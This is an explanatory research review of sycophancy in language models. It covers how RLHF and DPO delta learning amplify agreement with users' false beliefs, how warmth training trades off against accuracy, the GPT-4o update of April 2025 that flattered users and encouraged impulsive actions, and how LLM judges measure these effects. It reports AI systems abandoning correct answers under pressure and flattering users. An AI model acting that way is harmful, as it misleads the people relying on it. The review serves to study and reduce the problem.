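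### How a small bias in the labels can grow

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses prompts in which the user holds a false belief. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". A response can agree with the user or correct the mistake.

Ideal reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reweights the starting model's responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this setting.) Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the false belief, and let $m_a$ and $m_c$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and correcting responses. Training changes the share that agree by

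$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_a - m_c)}{p\,m_a + (1-p)\,m_c}$$

Agreement therefore rises whenever $m_a$ is larger than $m_c$. This is a special case of their main theorem, under which any behaviour becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's responses.

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing response gets 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. Agreement rises to 29% at β = 1, 40% at β = 0.5 and 65% at β = 0.25. Agreement stays lower if the model rarely agreed to begin with. Starting from 1%, it would reach only 2.7% at β = 0.5.

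The reward gap comes from the labels. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labellers correctly, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Labellers who chose the agreeing response just 62% of the time would produce the gap of 0.5 in the example.

Stronger optimisation doesn't always increase sycophancy, though. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises or falls depending on whether agreeing or corrective responses have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the few responses with very high rewards matter most. If those are excellent corrections, agreement can rise at first and then fall as optimisation gets stronger.

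Labellers might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when labellers judge responses to their own prompts, but they don't test this.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the reward gap, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's. For each prompt, chat models wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, scored the responses. The average reward was higher for correction on most prompts, but higher for agreement on roughly 30–40% of them.

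Even that figure may be too high. The two sets of instructions could have produced different styles, which may have affected the reward models' scores. In one of the listed prompt types, the user also suggests the correct answer. If the researchers counted those prompts, some of the reward for agreement was justified.

They then sampled several responses to each prompt from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and kept the one with the highest reward. With more samples, the kept response agreed more often on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others. This is a fairly weak test, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. None of the experiments tests the first link in the argument, that biased labels produce a biased reward model.

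Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_a}{m_c}\right)$$

In the example, a penalty of λ = 0.5 cancels the reward gap at every β and keeps agreement at 20%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the model ordinary RLHF would produce. But developers would need to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the correction in training. The correction also only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that starts out sycophantic stays that way.

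### Learning the difference between two models

The OLMo 3 pairs that needed no labeller come from delta learning, in which a stronger model writes every chosen response and a weaker model writes every rejected one.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows that direct preference optimization (DPO) can extend a difference between responses far beyond the training examples. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the original 5.9 to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings on both sides had almost no effect.

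Strong and weak models also differ in ways that developers don't mean to teach. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank and colleagues studied how readily models give up a correct answer. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged the answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." None of the challenges named another answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of correct answers that a model abandoned.

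OLMo-3-7B's rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. Nearly half of its DPO pairs came from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35% (38% in the full results). Training only on pairs that a GPT model had selected from the responses of 23 models produced a rate of 21%.

Qwen3-32B abandoned only 13.6% of its correct answers, and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. The trained model abandoned correct answers far more often than either of the models that wrote its training examples, much as the model in the headings experiment overshot both of its examples. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. But reversal is not a remedy, because accuracy on the full question set also fell, from 56% to 39%, partly because many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer.

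### The ratio of the writers' rates

When one model $C$ writes every chosen response and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities the two writers give the response. This reward is high for anything $C$ is much more likely to write than $R$. If it also applies when a user objects, giving in earns roughly $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the writers' sycophantic agreement rates. For OLMo 3's delta pairs, the ratio is 22.5 and its logarithm is 3.1. Across 15 trained models, with writers from three model families, this log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate (R² = 0.76).

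Size could also explain much of the pattern, because larger models often had higher sycophancy rates. In a calculation from the full results, the log-ratio of the writers' sizes predicts the trained model's rate about as well, with an R² of roughly 0.8. The most informative pairs are those in which the larger model was less sycophantic. Training started from a rate of 12.5% in each case.

| Chosen writer (its own rate) | Rejected writer (its own rate) | Trained model's rate |
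|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The OLMo-2 results support the sycophancy ratio as the explanation, since the trained model's rate rose when the smaller but more sycophantic model wrote the chosen responses. The Qwen3 results support model size instead. The two Qwen3 models that wrote the responses had similar rates, so the sycophancy ratio predicts little change in either direction, but the trained models' rates changed a lot. Some broader difference between strong and weak models is probably involved, possibly readiness to follow instructions, since several of the challenges include an instruction for the model to correct itself.

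### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues found no examples of the behaviour in OLMo 3's preference data. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, both responses did what the user asked and differed only in quality.

The researchers then looked for pairs that might encourage sycophancy less obviously. They measured how DPO had shifted the model's internal activations on the test questions, and removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed most in the same direction. Removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect, whereas in earlier work on a different behaviour, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced that behaviour by 63%. They also selected the 25,000 delta pairs that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. Training on these pairs with OLMo 3's settings made the model no more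 sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones.

The rate depended on the amount of data. Random samples of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 75,000 delta pairs gave rates of 14%, 18%, 27% and 31%. Each pair seems to carry a little of the difference between the writers, so a model can still learn that difference from the many pairs that remain after the most suspicious ones are removed.

The effect also appears with objectives other than DPO. Six others that contrast better and worse responses produced rates between 32% and 44%, although two of those models often failed to give a readable second answer. SFT on the chosen responses, which doesn't train the model away from rejected ones, produced a rate of 21%, and its increase was less than half of DPO's.

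### The counter-case of Tülu 3

In Tülu 3, another openly documented model, DPO slightly lowered the rate. The original recipe collected responses from a range of strong models and had GPT-4o score them, so the contrast between preferred and rejected responses didn't come from a single pair of models. Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate the writers' log-ratio because the data don't identify which model wrote each response. When they kept the prompts but had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write new responses, the rate more than doubled.

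Their additional tests used challenges that named a specific wrong answer, and these complicate the result:

| Model | Gives in when no alternative is named | Gives in when the user names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 after its original DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
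| Tülu 3 after DPO on new delta pairs | 27.0% | 59.7% |

Qwen3-0.6B accepts a named wrong answer slightly more often than Qwen3-32B does. Whether the delta pairs made Tülu 3 more sycophantic depends on the type of challenge. They made it more likely to abandon an answer after a bare challenge but less likely to accept a named wrong answer.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) supports the counter-case with a different test. DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to drop a correct answer after a bare objection, but made OLMo-2 more likely to do so. Both model families already showed this behaviour after SFT.

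Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, arguing that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 on three benchmarks. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine cases. On the benchmark closest to Blank and colleagues' test, OLMo 3's score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The rebuttals in that benchmark escalate from remarks such as "I think it's..." to justifications and citations. After SFT, OLMo 3 already gave in almost every time the user named an answer, so a test with such rebuttals probably leaves DPO less room to increase sycophancy.

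### Do labellers favour agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for label bias in three human preference datasets. An LLM judge rated how strongly each response validated the user's claims and whether those claims were valid.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Agrees equally | Agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
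| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the preferred response was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, or log-odds of roughly 0.35. Under the formula for ideal RLHF, a reward gap of that size would double the odds of agreement at β = 0.5 and multiply them by about 33 at β = 0.1. A weak preference in the labels could therefore have a large effect after strong optimisation.

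Much of this preference is legitimate, however, because agreeing with a valid claim isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is an exception, with a margin of 23.4 points on invalid moral or interpersonal claims and 14.2 on valid factual ones. On the same kind of invalid claim, the margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and -2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people labelling responses to their own prompts can't explain this difference by itself, because HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also judged replies to their own messages.

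Blank and colleagues used a judge model to find pairs in OLMo 3's preference data in which exactly one response endorsed the user's stance. The endorsing response was the chosen one in 87.3% of these pairs when the stance was true, but only 10.6% when it was false. Although the labels strongly opposed false agreement, DPO still made the model more likely to abandon correct answers.

### When the judge is a model

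Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from models or explicit rules could avoid inheriting labellers' biases, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how such feedback could introduce a similar bias. They had Claude write scoring instructions for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

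The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using a judge that followed either these instructions or ones that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions favoured the values and 36.9% when they favoured the opposites. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, and by the end it was in the same direction for all 20 values. Only the reward differed between the two conditions, and the growing gap fits the prediction that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward. But the researchers had picked values likely to show the effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

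Agreement also depends on the input a model receives after training. In tests of 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. Neither biased labels nor differences between writers directly explain this.

### What each explanation covers

When one model writes both responses, as in RLHF and some on-policy DPO, there is no difference between writers to learn, but biased labels can still raise sycophancy. The theory also explains why a small reward gap can have a large effect when β is low, and why models that rarely agree to begin with are less affected. But it treats each prompt separately, as if labellers had judged responses to every one, so it doesn't predict how a reward learned from ordinary requests will apply when a user objects.

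Differences between the models that wrote the responses explain why OLMo 3's sycophancy increased even though the labels disfavored false agreement. They also explain why replacing the responses in Tülu 3's data had such a large effect. They don't explain why a model such as Qwen3-32B became sycophantic. One reason could be biased labels in that model's own training, in which case delta learning would pass on a bias that came from people.

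The remedy also depends on the explanation. A penalty on false agreement addresses a biased reward. For differences between writers, Blank and colleagues recommend choosing writers with similar rates of sycophancy. Developers would still want the writers to differ in quality, since delta learning relies on that contrast. Training on pairs that preferred OLMo-2-32B to OLMo-2-7B suggests that this is possible, because the sycophancy rate barely changed while accuracy rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.6%.

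Chen and colleagues' candidate replies came from several sources, so differences between writers could matter in counselling data too. If most chosen replies came from a strong model and most rejected ones from the model in training, DPO could also have taught habits of the strong model that neither score measured. Having the same model write both replies in each pair would rule this out.

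## What does training for warmth cost in accuracy and candour?

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, especially when the user is sad or has suggested a wrong answer. The main evidence comes from five chat models that made more mistakes on factual questions after learning to imitate warm replies. A later study disputes how much of that loss comes from warmth, because training on ordinary replies can lower accuracy by a similar amount. OpenAI and Anthropic have described related problems in their own chatbots, mostly without experiments that could establish the cause.

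### How five models became warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. They took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, with equal numbers of factual, creative, technical and other kinds of request. GPT-4o, instructed to keep the meaning and facts the same, then rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style.

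Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rewritten replies produced warm versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the new models sounded warmer, and the models also scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, which compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Most of the gain came in the first two passes through the data, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass.

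The study used supervised fine-tuning, so it can show that warmth and accuracy conflict in some models, but not how training on preference pairs affects that conflict. Pairs that favour warmth might reduce accuracy more, since direct preference optimization can exaggerate the difference between chosen and rejected replies, or less, if the same pairs also reward accuracy.

### Errors, sadness and false beliefs

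The test questions covered trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (the disinformation part of the MASK benchmark) and medicine (MedQA). The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

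The researchers then added a sentence to each question, such as a remark about feeling down or a wrong guess ("I think the answer is London"). The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models' in each case.

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
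| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness made the biggest difference of any single emotion or relationship cue, widening the gap in error rates between warm and original models to 11.9 percentage points. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness had no clear effect on the gap. The July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), describes the gap as nearly doubling from a baseline of 6.8 points. The published version uses a baseline of 7.4 points and reports a 60% increase.

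In the analysis of false beliefs, warm models already made 6.8 points more errors when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater readiness to adopt the user's mistake. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above most of these averages and seems to describe particular models in the worst conditions.

### Did the training data teach more than tone?

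Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only lowered the average gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. This suggests that the warm models' loss of accuracy came from the warmth of the replies rather than from retraining on these conversations in general.

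But cold replies differ from warm ones in more than warmth. A model that learns to be direct and concise may do better on factual questions for that reason alone, which could hide some damage from the retraining. The warm replies may also have taught agreement as well as tone, because the researchers counted "validating language" as warm. They compared 50 of the 3,667 rewrites with the originals. If 2% of the rewrites had dropped a correction, there was a 36% chance that none of those would appear in the sample.

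*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control by training on the original replies without changing their tone. The study used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and three models with about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the benchmarks from the earlier study. Each cell gives the change after training on ordinary replies, then after training on warm ones.

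| Model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -2 / -6 | -9 / -9 | -2 / -3 |
| Qwen3-8B | -5 / -9 | -9 / -6 | -3 / -4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -14 / -5 | -3 / -2 | -10 / -9 |

Averaged over the nine cells, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on ordinary replies and 5.9 after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the long, varied conversations used for training and the short factual questions used for testing. This is a serious objection for small models. Warmth could still have had some effect on trivia, where accuracy fell 4 points more after training on warm replies than on ordinary ones for both Llama and Qwen3.

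The objection is weaker for the larger models. The cold-trained models had 32 billion parameters or more, and the only model in the Nature study to lose general knowledge was the one with 8 billion. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations, which gave their models more opportunity to drift. Their versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice, which leaves little room for a warm tone to soften an answer, and they ran no test comparable to adding a wrong guess to a factual question. Their separate sycophancy test could hardly detect an increase, because Llama gave the sycophantic answer over 96% of the time before any training.

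Prompting a model to be warm can lower its accuracy, which distribution shift also can't explain, since the model isn't retrained. Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and saw smaller, less consistent losses than with retraining, though the loss reached 14 points for Qwen-2.5-32B when users stated false beliefs. Shi and colleagues gave similar instructions to GPT-4o-mini, and its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content avoided that loss. The effect of such prompts is hard to predict, however, because on Llama-3.1-8B the warmth prompt raised accuracy in mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved it in medical reasoning.

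### Warmth that costs less

To reduce the mismatch, Shi and colleagues trained the same three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, all with warm answers. Accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA then changed by no more than 3 points. This appears to be good evidence that warmth needn't lower accuracy much.

But these models also became less warm than the ones trained on long conversations. On a set of mental-health questions, Llama's empathy score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after training on long conversations. DeepSeek's rose by 0.09 instead of 0.94, and Qwen3's fell. The new data may have protected accuracy partly by changing the models' manner less. The warm training did raise other empathy scores for most of the models, so some warmth remained.

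There are also signs that warmth training harms candour more than knowledge. One test pressures a model and checks whether it contradicts what it otherwise says is true. After the warm training on test-like questions, scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek. A second version of the data matched the tone to the subject, with firm replies where a user might want agreement and warm ones for emotional support. With that version, Llama fell by 8 points, Qwen3 rose by 20 and DeepSeek fell by 6. The firm replies also trained the models directly to disagree, so tone alone doesn't explain the difference. This evidence is tentative because the test has only 125 questions and, in the experiment with long conversations, the warm models did better than the ones trained on ordinary replies.

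The same study did not reproduce the extra harm from emotional messages. Putting sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks around questions lowered Llama's TriviaQA accuracy by 4 points before warmth training and 5 after. It lowered DeepSeek's by 4 points before and 1 after. However, these were the models that had gained less warmth, and the averages combine all four emotions.

Shi and colleagues also rewarded empathy directly through reinforcement learning, which is closer to preference training than SFT is. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and at staying honest under pressure. The result comes from a single run on one 7-billion-parameter model.

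The two studies suggest that, at least in small models, much of the average loss on plain questions could come from the retraining itself. The extra loss when a user is sad or mistaken is harder to explain that way, because general damage should affect every kind of message. This argument isn't conclusive, since a model that has lost some knowledge may also be easier to sway. Repeating the Nature experiment on its larger models, with GPT-4o rewriting the replies in a neutral tone, would help settle the question.

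### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

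OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with newer data and changes to memory. The company believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

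A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback 20%, the candid reply leads by 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, so training now favours it, even though neither signal has changed and user feedback may still be useful for most conversations.

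The update passed OpenAI's checks because none of them measured sycophancy. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because the user trials were positive. Those trials were a poor safeguard because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

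OpenAI observed the change in behaviour directly, but its explanation is a judgement, which it called an "early assessment". It gave no sycophancy rates for the two versions and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested that signal's role. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the change to too much focus on short-term feedback, which fits the later account but adds no independent evidence.

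The episode is at best a loose match for the trade-off that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, although they cite it as a sign that the trade-off already affects deployed systems. OpenAI said it wanted a more intuitive and effective default personality. The new signal rewarded approval, and users can approve of a response for many reasons besides warmth.

### Anthropic's tests on real conversations

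In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reported testing whether its Claude models could recover from sycophancy. Each model continued an old conversation in which an earlier Claude model might have been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic thinks these results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Its training for Haiku 4.5 emphasised pushing back, which users sometimes found excessive, and it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. Anthropic's explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's because the company knows how it trained the models. But it published no warmth scores to compare with the correction rates, and the models differ in many other ways, including size. The rates are also hard to interpret on their own because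 Anthropic didn't select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

Other results in the same post don't suggest a simple trade-off. In simulated conversations started from scratch, all three models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The company attributes part of that gain to the model acknowledging users' beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. Opus 4.5's softer manner may be a drawback mainly in conversations that have already gone wrong.

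A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked at where sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. In a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, an automatic classifier identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

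Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that staying neutral under pressure is harder for Claude because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic. But the data show only that pushback and sycophancy are associated, and people may push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude is already prone to agree.

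The company then created synthetic conversations about relationships, using the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. Claude wrote two replies in each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour. This is close to making on-policy preference pairs, although the study doesn't specify how the grades were used in training. When the new models continued real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas of advice.

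Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new data, because much else changed between the two models. The study also chose conversations in which older models had failed, which could have exaggerated the gain if some of those failures were Opus 4.6's. It reports no measure of warmth, so it can't show whether the new model became colder. One example suggests the model didn't have to become colder. A user asked whether some text messages were clingy, and Opus 4.7 answered that they weren't, but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described earlier in the conversation.

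### Warmth and bluntness in the models of 2026

Developers have also begun to watch for the opposite failure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report published with a model) describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, presumably meaning needlessly discouraging ones. The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the model's handling of mental health as comparable to Opus 5's. Neither statement shows how much warmth a model loses for a given reduction in sycophancy.

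*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy and failures of acknowledgement in eight recent models. Failures of acknowledgement include ignoring the user's feelings, misrepresenting them or overriding the user's choices. A simulated user pressed each model over five messages, for example by asking it, without new evidence, to take the user's side, and a judge model scored the two failures separately. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations, while seven of the eight failed to acknowledge the user properly in 5.5% or less.

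The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first. On four models, they also tried one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows the failure rates for two of the models.

| Model | System prompt | Sycophancy | Failure to acknowledge the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
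| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made them all worse at acknowledging the user. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of failing to do so rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. These effects come from instructions rather than training, but they show that the tension persists in models far stronger than those in the Nature study. A single-question test can also miss much of the problem, since 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply.

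The combined prompt, which asked for both goals, cut sycophancy by about half or more on all four models without making them worse at acknowledging the user, although the accuracy prompt reduced it further. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well in conversations unlike those in their test.

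## How are these trade-offs measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

Researchers usually score each goal separately, mostly using an LLM judge. The scores are fairly good evidence of which way a model's replies have shifted overall, but much weaker evidence about any single reply, because trained people often disagree with the judge and with each other. In the motivational interviewing study, human coders agreed least about goal persistence, the quality behind the main finding. Few studies score whole sessions, and there is even less evidence about real clients.

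### Separate scores for separate goals

A single overall score can hide a trade-off, because a gain on one goal can cancel a loss on another. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained one model for empathy alone. It won 93.6% of its comparisons with other models on empathy but only 47.8% on safety.

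Separate scores help only if they measure different things. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (-0.07) between goal persistence and relational attunement. They also scored real therapists' replies from sessions that experts had rated as good or poor. Attunement averaged 1.56 out of 3 in the good sessions and 0.49 in the poor ones, so that score agreed with the experts' ratings. Goal persistence was higher in the poor sessions (1.95) than in the good ones (1.66).

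The therapists in the poor sessions pursued the goal slightly more, which Chen and colleagues plausibly read as a sign of confrontation. A lower persistence score therefore isn't evidence of worse counselling by itself. Training against confrontation made Qwen3-8B more attuned and less persistent, which is also how the good sessions differed from the poor ones.

### Ratings and paired comparisons

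A judge can rate each reply on its own or choose between two replies. Ratings work badly when most replies are near the top of the scale. Before training, at least 131 of Qwen3-8B's 142 test replies had full marks for goal persistence, and its average rating barely moved even in the run where its win-rate fell to 0.38. Two replies can both deserve a 3 even if one pursues the goal more persistently, and only a direct comparison detects that difference.

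According to *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), earlier research found that judges' paired choices match human preferences better than their ratings do. In tests on academic papers, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of paired comparison came from where the ratings fell on the scale and disappeared after recalibration. But recalibration can't separate replies that all have full marks, so it wouldn't have helped much with Qwen3-8B.

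Paired comparisons don't measure the size of a difference. A loss counts the same whether the trained model dropped the subject of drinking or asked a slightly weaker question about it. Ratings are still useful for distinguishing these cases.

The two judges in the study also had different instructions. The rating judge was told that goal persistence "measures DIRECTION, not pushiness", while the judge for paired comparisons was asked only which reply "better keeps the session's goal alive". A judge could reasonably take that to mean the reply that pushes harder. Training against confrontation made Qwen3-8B push less, so part of its low win-rate could come from the wording of the question. Repeating the comparisons with the full rating rules would test this.

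### One result worked by hand

Llama-3.1-8B's result after training against capitulation shows how much the treatment of ties can matter. On goal persistence, the trained model won 17 comparisons, tied 89 and lost 36:

$$\text{win-rate} = \frac{17 + 0.5 \times 89}{142} = 0.433$$

Chen and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.354 to 0.515 for this figure, using the Wilson method, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion. Because the interval includes parity (0.5), in the main text they treat the result as no change.

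They also used McNemar's test, which drops the ties and asks whether chance could explain how the other 53 comparisons split. With no real difference, each model should win about half of them:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(17-36)^2}{17+36} = 6.81, \qquad p = 0.009$$

If the two models were equally persistent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time (p = 0.013 in an exact version of the test). By this test, the trained model became less persistent.

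The Wilson interval and the test give different results mainly because the Wilson formula assumes that every comparison is a full win or a full loss. The 89 ties each score 0.5, which makes the scores much less variable than the formula assumes, so the interval is too wide. An interval based on the actual spread of the scores would run from about 0.38 to 0.48, which excludes parity (0.5) and is consistent with the test.

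The result could still be due to chance. Chen and colleagues tested the capitulation penalty on three models and two goals, and the chance that at least one of six independent tests would reach p = 0.009 with no real effect is about 5%. The 142 test conversations also cover only nine topics. Both methods treat every comparison as independent, but replies about the same topic may go wrong in similar ways, so all the study's results are somewhat less certain than the intervals suggest.

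### Biases in LLM judges

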